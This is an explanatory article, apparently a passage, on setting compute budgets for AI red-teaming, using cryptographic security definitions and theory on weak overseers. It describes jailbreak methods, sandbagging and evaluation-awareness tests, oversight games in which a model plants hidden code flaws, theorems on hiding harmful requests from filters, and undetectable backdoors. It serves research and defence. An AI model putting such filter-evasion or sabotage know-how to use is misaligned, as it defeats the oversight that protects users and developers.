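# How to set fair compute budgets between red teams and the AI systems they test

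## What is being budgeted, and what could make a budget fair?

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before someone with worse intentions does. The name comes from American military war games, which pitted "blue teams" against enemy "red teams". Computer security specialists borrowed the term for exercises in which people with hacking skills try to break into a particular physical or digital target. For AI systems, the meaning is looser. According to *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), many people use it for any group of testers who try to "break" a model by getting unwanted output from it.

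In a red-team exercise, the testers have a limited number of days, queries and computer hours, and the AI system also uses computing power, sometimes a great deal on a single answer. The result depends on both budgets. If a red team sends ten messages without success, it has learned only that ten messages from that team, with that method, were not enough. If the report gives only "no successful attack", a reader can't tell this result from a failure after ten million messages. How large one budget should be relative to the other depends on the kind of test and on what "fair" means, and testers use both "test" and "fair" loosely.

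### Who attacks whom

The *target* is the AI system under test, including any filters around it. The *red team* consists of the people or models that try to make the target fail. Red teams often use an AI model of their own, the *attacker model*, to write attacks. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran more than 600 pairings of attacker model and target in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. An *overseer* is a person or model that judges whether the target's work or behaviour is acceptable.

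Most tests also need a scorer, which decides whether an attempt counts as a success. More than half of the evaluation tools in a CSET survey offered an AI model for this job. (Papers often call the scorer a "judge", which invites confusion with the overseer. The overseer is part of what the test examines. The scorer is part of the measuring equipment, though it runs up a compute bill like everything else.)

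A capability test measures what the target can do, such as finding a security hole in a program. Neither side is supposed to act as an adversary, and the testers help the target with good prompts, tools and plenty of compute, which is called *elicitation*. But the target may underperform on purpose, which is called *sandbagging*. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, checked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for this by letting the model understand that high scores might lead to the removal of its skills or block its release. The model still answered correctly. However, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that in 52% of those samples the model's written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, against 0% in the comparison condition.

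In a safeguard test, the red team plays people who want forbidden output, and the test measures whether the target's protections hold against them. CSET compares this to a bank that hires people to break into its own vault. The team might use lockpicks and rope to imitate burglars, or personnel files to imitate con artists. If its tools don't match the threat being tested, the test can give the bank a false sense of security.

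An oversight test measures whether an overseer catches bad work, and here the target plays the adversary. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) sets up several games between a "Houdini", which tries to defeat oversight, and a "Guard", which tries to stop it. In one game, Houdini plants a hidden flaw in a program. Houdini wins if the program still passes its original tests, gives a wrong output on an input Houdini chooses, and gets past the Guard's inspection. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement used by other researchers, who assign a model the wrong answer to a question half the time and have it argue for that answer in front of a weaker judge.

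Compute given to the target, for example by letting it think for longer, goes to the defence in a safeguard test and to the attack in an oversight test.

OpenAI divides the field slightly differently, into capability, safeguards and comparison between models. Testers can compare models using any of the three tests above. OpenAI also leaves open how outsiders should test for misaligned behaviour, the category that oversight tests roughly fit.

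### What there is to spend

In image recognition research, the natural budget for attackers is how far they may alter the picture. Text has no good equivalent, since a realistic attacker can type nearly anything, so researchers limit effort instead. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for this research, measures effort by the number of queries, the elapsed time and the number of FLOPs (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps engineers use to count compute). A fourth common measure is the number of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads or writes. Tokens are the usual unit for *test-time compute*, the compute a model uses while working on a task.

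*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts queries to the target, or *target calls*, separately from queries to the attacker model, or *attacker calls*. Each separately generated response counts as one target call, even if a single request returns a whole batch. The separation matters because the target's owner can see only the target calls. Repeated hostile queries run into rate limits or get an account suspended, while a red team can query a model on its own machines without either restriction.

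Expert hours, money and access are harder to measure. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose AI models, commits its signatories to give evaluators staff and engineering support, along with enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. It also calls for access, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. In practice, testers can get less. Some told reporters for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that they now get days instead of weeks, and researchers often share a single rate-limited connection to the model with other testers. These resources are only partly interchangeable. Money buys computers, but it doesn't lift a query cap that someone else has set.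 Some of what testers need is also expensive. For example, a harder hacking test may require unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

### From tokens to FLOPs

For language models of the usual transformer design, a rule of thumb turns tokens into compute:

FLOPs ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which is why the estimate has a factor of 2. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) set out the estimate, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) still treats it as standard.

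An attacker model with 8 billion parameters uses 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 1,000 = 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOPs to write a 1,000-token prompt. A dense target model, which uses all of its 400 billion parameters for every token, needs 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs to write a 1,000-token answer, or 50 times as much. A red team that makes one attacker call for each target call therefore uses only 2% as much compute as the target.

Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the rule should count only those active parameters. If the 400-billion-parameter target activated 40 billion at a time, the gap would shrink from fiftyfold to fivefold. The rule should also count the tokens a model reads, which use about as much compute per token as the ones it writes. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) cites usage data from OpenRouter, a service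 that passes requests to many models. The average request had about 5,400 tokens of prompt and 600 of response, so counting only the response would miss nine tenths of the tokens.

The rule also omits part of the compute used by attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others, as *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) points out. The omitted part grows with the length of the text. In the fuller formula that Kaplan and colleagues give, it equals the main term when the text's length in tokens is twelve times the model's width, which is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. For a width of 8,192, that happens at about 98,000 tokens. A short chat stays far below that length, but an agent that works for hours may reach it.

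*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) adds up the FLOPs used by each part of three kinds of attack. The one that uses the least compute puts a forbidden request into a ready-made template, so it needs compute only for the target's reply and the scorer's verdict. PAIR adds the compute of an attacker model, which rewrites the prompt after each failure. GCG, which needs access to the target's parameters, tunes a string of characters by calculating which changes would help. Each GCG step adds a backward pass through the target and 128 trial runs, so ten steps of GCG use far more compute than ten steps of the template attack, even though the step counts are the same. Researchers disagree about whether FLOPs or calls are the better measure, but the two clearly aren't interchangeable.

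### Four meanings of "fair"

**Equal to the target's own budget.** The tester may use as much compute as the target does, as in a match between two players with the same clock. Most people probably picture this kind of budget first, but it is hard to find in the literature. The closest example is from Engels and colleagues, who had models play both Houdini and Guard, so that some of the games set a model against itself. That equalises the models but not the compute each one uses.

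A red team's budget could be fair if it is **equal to a real attacker's budget**. The red team then stands in for a *reference attacker* and should have what that person or group would have. A draft from NIST, the US standards agency, gives the reason, which is that misuse risk comes partly from the motivations, resources and constraints of malicious actors. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, advises developers to name the attackers they have in mind when they state what a safeguard must do. Cryptographers go further and write the attacker's limits into their definitions of security. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* gives the example of roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million for one operation. But those are hackers attacking a company's own security, and someone trying to talk a chatbot past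 its filters may be quite different.

**Equal across the attacks or models under comparison.** If one attack gets 100 target calls and another gets 5, we can't learn much about which is better from their success rates. Giving both the same number makes the comparison fair in this sense, but somebody still has to choose the number, and that choice can change which attack does better. A study by He and colleagues compared TAP, in which an attacker model searches through variants of a prompt, with Best-of-N, which keeps sending random variations. Against a small Llama model, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five target calls and Best-of-N on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%.

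By one standard, a budget's fairness depends only on whether it is large enough to support the claim the testers want to make. If a target's score on a capability test is still rising when the budget runs out, OpenAI says evaluators should report the score as a lower bound, not as the limit of what the target can do. OpenAI also warns that a safeguard test with too large a budget can overstate how likely or severe a problem is.

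OpenAI's playbook contains three of the four. It recommends a fixed budget for comparisons, the strongest credible effort for capability claims, and effort matched to the adversary's for safeguards.

A hypothetical test shows how much the four can differ. A company tests whether its target will comply with one forbidden request. The target is the dense 400-billion-parameter model from above, and the attacker is the 8-billion-parameter model. Prompts and answers are 1,000 tokens each. To keep the arithmetic short, the example leaves out reading and scoring.

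- If the red team may spend what the target spends on one answer, it can draft fifty prompts and send the best.
- Suppose the company worries about a lone customer who would try 40 times a day and lose the account after five days. That makes 200 target calls, with one draft for each.
- Suppose instead that the company wants to rank two attacks, one that drafts a new prompt for every call and one that makes random changes without any attacker model. It gives each of them 100 target calls.
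- Or the company wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that a single attempt of this kind succeeds less than once in a thousand tries. If the attempts are independent, it needs about 3,000 of them without a success.

| Budget matched to | Target calls | Attacker calls | Attacker-model FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's compute | 1 | 50 | 8 × 10¹⁴ |
| The lone customer | 200 | 200 | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ |
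| The rival attack | 100 for each attack | 100 for one, 0 for the other | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ for one, 0 for the other |
| The one-in-a-thousand claim | 3,000 | 3,000 | 4.8 × 10¹⁶ |

Changing the target also affects the budgets differently. Suppose the company turns on a reasoning mode, and the target now writes 20,000 tokens for each answer instead of 1,000. A red team matched to the target's compute goes from fifty drafts to a thousand. The customer still has 200 tries, and the other two rows don't change either, although each target call now costs the company twenty times as much.

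## How does cryptography define what an attacker may spend?

A cipher scrambles messages with a secret key, and an attacker who tries every possible key will eventually find the right one. A 128-bit key could take up to 2¹²⁸ tries, which would take an extremely long time but would still succeed. Practical ciphers are therefore secure only against attackers with limited resources, and a definition of security has to state those limits. Cryptographers have two standard ways to state them.

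### Polynomials or actual numbers

The older, *asymptotic* definition covers a family of ciphers, one for each value of a security parameter k, which is roughly the key length. The family is secure if every attacker whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in k (k², say, or k¹⁰⁰) has only a *negligible* chance of success. "Negligible" means that the chance eventually shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in k. The attacker may use a far larger polynomial than the one the designer fixes for honest users.

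This definition is convenient for proofs because it doesn't depend on the details of any machine. But it doesn't guarantee security at any particular key length. A scheme can satisfy the definition even if an attacker could break the scheme in an afternoon at the key length people use.

*A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1997) replaced polynomial bounds with specific numbers. Its *concrete* definition uses a game in which a referee picks a secret key and flips a coin. The attacker submits pairs of equally long messages. Depending on the coin, the referee encrypts either the left message of every pair or the right one, and the attacker guesses which. Because a blind guess is correct half the time, the attacker's score is its *advantage*, which is the probability that it answers "right" when the referee encrypts the right-hand messages minus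 the probability that it answers "right" when the referee encrypts the left-hand ones. The advantage is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for an attacker that always guesses correctly.

A scheme is (t, q, ε)-secure if no attacker with running time t and q queries has an advantage above ε, even using an attack nobody has thought of yet.

In the full version of their paper (2000), Bellare and colleagues argue that running time (t) and the number of queries (q) are very different resources in practice. Attackers can compute on their own machines for as long as they can pay, but each query needs an answer from somebody who holds the key. Earlier authors had mostly ignored q. A limit on t does also limit q, since an attacker can't make more queries than it has time for, but it doesn't separate the two resources. AI red teams have the same reason to count target calls separately from attacker calls.

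The kind of query matters as well as the number. The paper analyses three ways of encrypting long messages and proves good bounds for all of them against an attacker that can only request encryptions. If the attacker can also request decryptions, simple, well-known attacks break all three.

### Two worked examples

Suppose an attacker can try 2⁸⁰ keys of a cipher with a 128-bit key and knows no better method. The chance that the right key is among them is

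2⁸⁰ / 2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁴⁸,

or about one in 280 trillion. A computer that tried a billion keys per second would need 38 million years to get even that far. The attacker needs hardly any queries, only a few messages whose encryption it knows, to check the keys against. For AES, the most widely used cipher of this type, Bellare and Rogaway once conjectured that the best attack does about this well, apart from a similarly tiny term for queries. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, quote the conjecture in order to attack it, for reasons that come up below.

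Cryptographers sometimes combine an attacker's computation and probability of success into one number by dividing t by ε. Some call the result the "work factor", as Galbraith notes in *Security levels in cryptography*. In this example, it is 2⁸⁰ / 2⁻⁴⁸ = 2¹²⁸, and it would be the same for an attacker who tried only a thousand keys.

Queries matter much more if the attacker is looking for repeats. A block cipher encrypts text in blocks of n bits, and under one key it never turns two different blocks into the same output, although a random function sometimes would. Many security proofs treat the cipher as if it were a random function, and Bellare and colleagues show that this substitution adds at most q²/2ⁿ⁺¹ to the attacker's advantage after q queries. As in the birthday paradox, q outputs form about q²/2 pairs, and two random outputs match with probability 1/2ⁿ.

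If an attacker makes q = 2³² queries (about 4.3 billion), the bound is 2⁶⁴/2⁶⁵ = 1/2 for the 64-bit blocks of the old DES cipher and 2⁶⁴/2¹²⁹ = 2⁻⁶⁵ for the 128-bit blocks of AES. The 64-bit bound is slightly pessimistic, since the true chance of a repeat among 2³² random 64-bit outputs is about 39%. With 64-bit blocks, that many queries come to only 34 gigabytes of data. The formula doesn't include the attacker's computing power.

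The two resources also can't be converted into each other at a fixed rate. Doubling the number of keys tried doubles the chance of success, while doubling the number of queries quadruples the birthday term. For two of their three encryption methods, Bellare and colleagues describe attacks that achieve about a third of the upper bound, so the true insecurity of an ideal version lies in a narrow range.

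### Finding the attack, storing it and running it in a hurry

The time t covers running an attack but not finding it. Bernstein and Lange show how much work that can omit, using P-256, a standard elliptic curve, as one example. The attacker sees a public key, which is a point on the curve, and wants the secret number behind it. The usual method hops pseudorandomly from point to point until two trails meet, which takes about 2¹²⁸ additions. If the attacker first uses about 2¹⁷⁰ additions to build a table of about 2⁸⁵ points, they can then break any key on the curve with considerable probability in about 2⁸⁶ additions. This works because a new trail soon meets an earlier one that leads to a point in the table.

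The standard definition counts only the 2⁸⁶, because "all attackers" includes one with the table already built in, even if nobody could ever build that table. By this definition the curve has lost 42 bits of security, but Bernstein and Lange stress that its users have nothing to worry about, since the whole attack, including building the table, takes far more computation than the ordinary one.

They recommend two fixes. The first is to consider only attacks that somebody could construct, rather than all attacks that exist mathematically. The second is to account for memory by multiplying the chip's area by its running time. A table of 2⁸⁵ entries needs an enormous chip, and its whole area counts for as long as the attack runs. By this measure, the best attack with precomputation takes about as many resources as the usual attack without it.

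AI red-teaming has a similar gap. The template attack in *Risk Under Pressure* uses so little compute partly because somebody else has already found the template. But unlike the P-256 table, a jailbreak template is feasible to search for, and anyone can copy it once it's public. Leaving out the compute used in the search therefore seems right if the reference attacker would download the template, but wrong if the testers want to rank attack methods or estimate what it would take to break a new target on which the old templates no longer work.

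A deadline can also increase the total computing an attack requires. Grover's algorithm, a search method for quantum computers, would find a 128-bit key in about 2⁶⁴ steps instead of 2¹²⁸, but the steps must run one after another. To finish sooner, an attacker can divide the keys among a hundred quantum computers, but the search becomes only ten times faster, so the total computing rises tenfold. NIST's *Security (Evaluation Criteria)*, written for its competition to choose encryption that can withstand quantum computers, therefore limits how many operations a quantum attack may perform in sequence. The suggested limits range from 2⁴⁰, roughly what the quantum computers envisioned at the time could perform in a year, to 2⁹⁶, which would take a thousand years on hardware near the physical limits. Under the one-year limit, breaking AES-128 takes 2¹³⁰ quantum operations by NIST's formula. The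 cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda calculates that Grover's attack on AES-128 would take about 4 × 10²³ times as much computing as a quantum attack on 256-bit elliptic curves.

Some attacks on language models also have to run in steps, one after another. PAIR, for example, can't generate its next prompt until the target has replied. Extra computers can run more PAIR attacks side by side, but they can't make one long attack finish sooner. A red team with three days might be badly short of time even if its compute budget matches that of an attacker with three months.

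### Strength by comparison with a known cipher

NIST set up five security categories for competitors, each tied to a cipher or hash function (which condenses data into a short fingerprint) that experts already understood fairly well. It didn't ask for an exact number of "bits of security" because nobody knew what quantum algorithms people would discover or how fast quantum computers would become. To qualify for a category, a scheme must take at least about as many computing resources to break as the reference cipher or hash function, by every measure NIST considers relevant.

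| Category | Reference task | Ordinary operations | Quantum operations, one-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find an AES-128 key | 2¹⁴³ | 2¹³⁰ |
| 2 | Find a collision in a 256-bit hash | 2¹⁴⁶ | no estimate |
| 3 | Find an AES-192 key | 2²⁰⁷ | 2¹⁹³ |
| 4 | Find a collision in a 384-bit hash | 2²¹⁰ | no estimate |
| 5 | Find an AES-256 key | 2²⁷² | 2²⁵⁸ |

The first row lists 2¹⁴³ rather than 2¹²⁸ because it counts elementary operations, and testing a single key takes thousands of them. Researchers sometimes make mistakes in such counts. *CryptAttackTester* (2024) presents software that requires them to fully define an attack and the computation it uses, then checks the predictions on small cases. The paper reports various errors in published claims. It estimates that trying AES-128 keys one by one takes a median of slightly under 2¹⁴² bit operations, close to NIST's figure.

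NIST also allows for queries. Submitters may assume that the attacker obtains at most 2⁶⁴ decryptions or signatures, far fewer than the 2¹⁴³ or more operations it can perform on its own.

A comparable scheme for AI might rate a new model as "at least as hard to jailbreak as model X, under the same budget". Evaluators would then not have to define how much security is enough in absolute terms. But a suitable model X is hard to find, because AI companies replace their models within months, whereas AES has been a standard since 2001 and has had more scrutiny than almost any other cipher.

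### The attacker gets more than the user

None of these definitions matches the attacker's budget to the honest user's. Trying one AES-128 key takes around 2¹⁵ bit operations, and encrypting one block should take about the same. The attacker in category 1 gets roughly 2¹²⁸ times as much. Bernstein and Lange open their paper with a milder example, in which an attacker with 2¹⁰⁰ bit operations and 2⁵⁰ blocks of data should still succeed only about one time in a million. Security practitioners sort real attackers into tiers by their resources, but a good cipher should withstand even those with the most resources by a wide margin.

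Cryptographers can allow the attacker this much computation because extra security adds so little work for the user. AES-256 puts each block through 14 rounds of scrambling where AES-128 uses 10, so encryption takes about 40% more work, while finding the key takes 2¹²⁹ times as much. Of the four meanings of "fair", cryptography uses the real attacker's budget plus an enormous margin.

### Where the analogy with language models breaks down

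Nobody has proved that a language model's safeguards are hard to get past, or that practical ciphers are hard to break. NIST says that security proofs generally rest on unproven assumptions, but the assumptions in cryptography are well supported. The usual argument, as Bernstein and Lange describe it, combines an exact definition of security, a theorem that some complicated protocol is almost as secure as the AES cipher inside it, and a conjecture that attacks on AES won't get dramatically better. This lets cryptanalysts concentrate on AES instead of studying hundreds of protocols separately. AI developers have no theorem that carries confidence over from a well-studied model to a new one, so testing more or less starts again with each release.

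Some theoretical results apply to AI oversight. Interactive proofs let a weak checker verify a strong prover's claims if the claims are precise enough. In a theorem about prompt filters, cryptographic hardness helps an attacker get past filters that have less compute than the model. Neither result tells us how much compute an attacker would need to break a chatbot's safeguards, as a 128-bit key length does for a cipher.

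A red team also can't measure ε, because ε limits what every possible attacker within the budget can achieve, and a red team tries only a handful. Its best result shows that the target is *at least* that insecure. Bellare and colleagues could bound ε from above with a proof, which the red team doesn't have.

Cryptography and red teaming also differ in the size of ε. In He and colleagues' study, Best-of-N got past the small Llama model on nearly every request within 100 target calls. An attack on a safer model might succeed only once in a thousand attempts, but if the attempts are independent, the attacker has an even chance of success after 693 of them. If each attempt succeeded with probability 2⁻⁴⁸, an attacker who made 2³² attempts would have only about a 1 in 65,000 chance of success. Cryptographers can therefore allow a huge budget and still expect the attack to fail. A red team that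 allowed a similar budget against current language models would probably succeed on nearly everything, so its results wouldn't distinguish a fairly good safeguard from a terrible one. It would learn more from the success rate at several smaller budgets.

Better attacks on AI systems keep appearing, too. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) lists cases from image recognition, artwork protection and jailbreaking in which defences withstood fixed attacks but later failed against adaptive ones.

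Cryptography seemed much calmer until 2026, when AI models found a series of new attacks there too. HAWK, a signature scheme in a NIST competition, had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, cut the work needed to break its smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. Finding the attack took about 60 hours and $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Schneier's *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) relays results from a benchmark on which models found a previously unknown way to recover keys from one cipher and an error in another scheme's published security proof. In December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that tests of unreleased models had turned up weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in NIST's new post-quantum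 standards.

So the difference is partly one of margin. Mythos also made the best attack on a weakened AES, with 7 rounds instead of 10, 200 to 800 times faster. But the attacker would have to get 2¹⁰⁵ messages of its choice encrypted, which is infeasible however fast its computers are. Another Claude model found a new quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that a panel of cryptographers estimated this attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. Because cryptographers state how much computation and data an attack needs, outsiders could tell fairly quickly that neither result was an emergency. They can't tell whether a jailbreak is an emergency from a report that only says a new one was found.

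Cryptanalysts attack weakened versions of a cipher to estimate the full cipher's security margin. AI developers could similarly remove a target's filters one at a time and record how the compute needed for a successful attack changes.

### Borrowing the bookkeeping

Libon and colleagues apply accounting very much like the cryptographers' to *distillation*, in which an attacker sends prompts to a company's model (the teacher) and trains a smaller model (the student) on the answers. They describe the attacker by a triple (Q, D, P). Q is the query budget, the total number of calls to the teacher. D is the data budget, the number of different prompts the attacker has. P is the interface profile, which covers what the attacker can send, what the company does to the answers, and what comes back. P corresponds to the cryptographers' distinction between attackers who can request decryptions and attackers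 who can't.

They tried this out on antidistillation sampling, a defence that skews the teacher's choice of words so that its answers make poor training material. The defence's original evaluation sent each prompt once. The student's accuracy fell by around 40%, at the price of a 20% drop in the teacher's. Libon and colleagues kept the same 5,231 maths problems and changed the attacker:

- Deleting repetitive passages from the collected answers took no extra queries and already recovered much of the student's lost accuracy.
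- With at least twice as many queries as prompts, the attacker could ask again after wrong answers. At the three weakest of the five settings tested, this almost cancelled the defence.
- Making every answer begin with the word "First", which some companies' interfaces permit, added about 5 percentage points at every query budget.

The same defence thus looks strong or nearly useless depending on Q and P, which is good evidence for stating them.

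The paper also proposes setting Q to at least the number of tries honest users need, since the defence spoils some answers and they have to ask again. If an honest user needed 1.5 tries per problem on average, the attacker would get about 7,800 calls for the 5,231 problems. Libon and colleagues call this the *matched-utility budget*. It is very small by cryptographic standards, so it makes more sense as a minimum than as a full test, but it was enough for a near-complete recovery at the stronger settings.

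The weak point is that the paper treats local compute as unlimited, because the company controls access to the teacher but not the attacker's own machines. That's true, and the amount of compute hardly matters for deleting repetitions or training a small student. The assumption is also cautious, because a defence that survives unlimited local compute will survive a limited amount. But cryptographers count computation (t) separately from queries (q) and limit both. With unlimited compute, an attacker could break AES too, by trying all 2¹²⁸ keys.

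Treating local compute as free also fits badly with the paper's advice to set the query and data budgets by what the attacker could afford relative to its next-best option, such as training a comparable model from scratch. If local compute were free, the largest cost of training from scratch would disappear, and the attacker would have much less reason to distil anything.

For red-teaming, adding local compute to the triple as a fourth entry would solve most of this, even if the testers leave it unlimited. The lone customer from the earlier example used 3.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs to write one draft for each target call. Writing a thousand drafts for each call and sending only the best would raise that to 3.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs without changing the triple.

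## Can an overseer with less compute than the model be enough in theory?

An overseer usually has much less compute than the model it watches. A filter that used as much as the model would double the compute needed for every answer, and a person can read only a small part of what an agent writes in a day. Theorists have proved that this shortage makes some kinds of oversight impossible but does not weaken others.

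### Filters that run faster than the model

A prompt filter reads each message before the model does and blocks the ones that would lead to harmful output. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that no fast filter can protect certain models. In their setting, nobody trusts the model. The filter's builders can send it prompts and watch what comes back, but they can't see its parameters. There is also a source of innocent prompts, varied enough to produce a great many different ones, and the filter has to let those through. (Otherwise it could simply block everything.)

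Their main theorem is that for any such source of innocent prompts, there are a model and an attacker for which filtering fails. The attacker's prompts get harmful output from the model, but no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell them apart from innocent ones. The attacker needs only about as much compute as the source.

The theorem assumes that a certain kind of *time-lock puzzle* is secure. Such a puzzle is quick to make but takes a set amount of time to solve, no matter how many computers work on it in parallel. In the 1996 version that Ball and colleagues use, the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two large primes. Nobody knows a shortcut that uses only n, but the puzzle's maker also knows the two primes and can use them to replace the exponent 2ᵗ with a much smaller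 one. If t is a trillion and n has 2,048 bits, the maker needs a few thousand multiplications instead of a trillion.

The attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model extracts the puzzle, solves it, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that has to stop before it can solve the puzzle can't tell that the prompt contains one.

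If the model cooperates with the attacker, a filter can fail even when it has more compute than the model. Suppose the model and the attacker share a secret key, or the model has a public key that anyone can use to encrypt messages to it. Then every polynomial-time filter fails. These versions rest on weaker assumptions than time-lock puzzles. The shared-key version needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and the public-key version needs public-key encryption.

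An output filter sees the model's answer as well as the prompt. Ball and colleagues prove that here, too, a model can produce harmful outputs that no efficient filter can tell from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. They define harm using an "oracle" that stands for real-world consequences, and in their construction the oracle in effect solves a puzzle that would take any filter too long. So the theorem covers outputs whose harm nobody could work out beforehand, such as a business plan with obscure side effects. They point out that output filters are trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise.

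A filter could also reword every prompt, instead of blocking some, to destroy any request hidden in the exact wording. Ball and colleagues show that this fails if there is a text watermark that survives the same kind of rewording, because the attacker can hide the request in the same way. Researchers have not yet settled how much rewording a watermark can provably survive.

### How far these theorems reach

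All of this concerns what some specially built model could do within a given running time. Ball and colleagues call their model's behaviour contrived, and nobody has shown that a chatbot trained in the usual way solves puzzles hidden in its prompts. On innocent prompts their model almost always behaves exactly like a normal one. A red team that tested it on typical inputs would therefore probably find nothing wrong, and that finding would be accurate for those inputs.

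The main theorem also requires a large gap in running time. If the model takes about t steps, the theorem rules out filters that take well under tᵋ steps, where ε is some unspecified number between 0 and 1. If ε is 1/2 and the model takes 10¹⁴ steps, for example, the theorem rules out filters that take far fewer than 10⁷ steps, but not a filter with a tenth of the model's compute. Someone who believes that repeated squaring has no shortcuts would expect that filter to fail too. Like asymptotic definitions of security in cryptography, the result gives no figure for any particular system.

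FLOPs are also the wrong unit here, because the squarings have to run one after another. A filter that spread its work over a thousand chips could use more FLOPs than the model and still not finish in time.

The main theorem doesn't apply to a filter as strong as the model. Ball and colleagues reply that someone would have to align such a filter and might as well use it in place of the model. That reply seems hasty, because a company could run a strong filter on a small share of its traffic, or train a second model only to judge.

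They conclude that safety requires access to the model's internals, but access may not be enough for a weak overseer. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), notes from an MIT lecture, defines an *undetectable backdoor* as one that a malicious trainer plants in a classifier so that no efficient test can distinguish that classifier from an honestly trained one. Cryptographers have built such backdoors for some kinds of classifier, and some of these backdoors remain undetectable even when the tester can inspect the parameters.

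### Answering correctly without spotting the attack

A defender may not need to detect an attack if it can use *mitigation*, which means responding well despite the attack. In image recognition, detection and mitigation are equivalent if compute is unlimited. Tramèr's *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) shows how to turn a detector that withstands changes up to some size into a classifier that withstands changes half as large. Given a suspicious picture, the classifier searches all the pictures close to it for one that the detector accepts, and uses that picture's label. This search would take far too long in practice.

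Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, began a study of the difference between the two when compute is limited. They have since rewritten the paper with a third author, as *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025). The new version describes an artificial task in which mitigation works and detection doesn't:

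- Each question is a point on a long chain of computation, and a correct answer is any point far enough along from it. For a question at step ℓ, "far enough" means at least √ℓ steps further.
- A company spends S steps on training and then publishes a fixed model that is cheap to run.
- The attacker feeds the model's answers back to it as new questions. After about √S rounds, the chain has run past anything the training could have computed, and the model gives a wrong answer.
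- The attacker also encrypts the questions, so the defender can't see how far along the chain they are and can't flag the dangerous ones.

A defender that can compute after seeing the question can carry the encrypted chain about √S steps further. It then answers correctly, although it never learns whether the question was an attack. With a training budget of S = 10¹² steps, this takes about a million steps per question, which is far less than training takes but more than the low-compute fixed model can use. Gluch and colleagues point out that their defender does a separate calculation instead of reusing the trained model, so it isn't quite a model that thinks for longer.

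They also prove a theorem about budget ratios for classification, where each input has one correct label. For every learnable task, either an attacker with budget S has one attack that fools every defender with a budget of about √S, or a defender with budget S can withstand every attacker with a budget of about √S, or both. The theorem doesn't establish which of these holds for a given task.

### Checking a matrix product

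Checking an answer sometimes takes much less compute than producing it. Suppose a cloud company claims that C is the product of two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, A and B. Computing the product by the standard method takes a billion (1,000³) multiplications. In the 1970s the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the claim with far fewer. The checker chooses a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones, computes Br and then A(Br), and compares the result with Cr. Computing Br, A(Br) and Cr takes a million multiplications each, so one round takes three million.

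If C is correct, the two results always match. If C is wrong, AB − C has a nonzero entry, say in column j. With the other entries of r fixed, that entry's row of (AB − C)r has one value when the j-th entry of r is 0 and a different value when it is 1, so at most one of the two can be zero. A wrong C therefore passes a round with probability at most 1/2. Ten rounds take about 30 million multiplications, and a wrong C passes all ten with probability at most 1/1,024. Twenty rounds would bring that below one in a million.

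This guarantee holds however much compute the company has, but only if the company can't predict r. A company that knew all ten lists in advance could easily construct a wrong C that passes.

Freivalds' check is a simple relative of an *interactive proof*, in which a weak verifier asks a powerful, untrusted prover a series of random questions. The verifier accepts honest provers' claims and almost always rejects dishonest ones. Shamir proved in 1992 that a polynomial-time verifier can check any computation that fits in polynomial memory, even if the computation takes exponential time. In *doubly-efficient* interactive proofs, the prover's work stays manageable too.

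But these proofs need an exact description of the computation. If the task is to draft a contract, nobody can write a program that decides whether a clause is acceptable, so a person has to judge it. Complexity theorists model the person as a black box that answers questions, and the general theorem fails when the computation includes such a box. It fails because a computation may depend on every one of ten thousand human judgements, and the verifier then has to check them all (Chen, Kalai and Xi, *How to Avoid Debate*, 2026).

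### Adding an opponent

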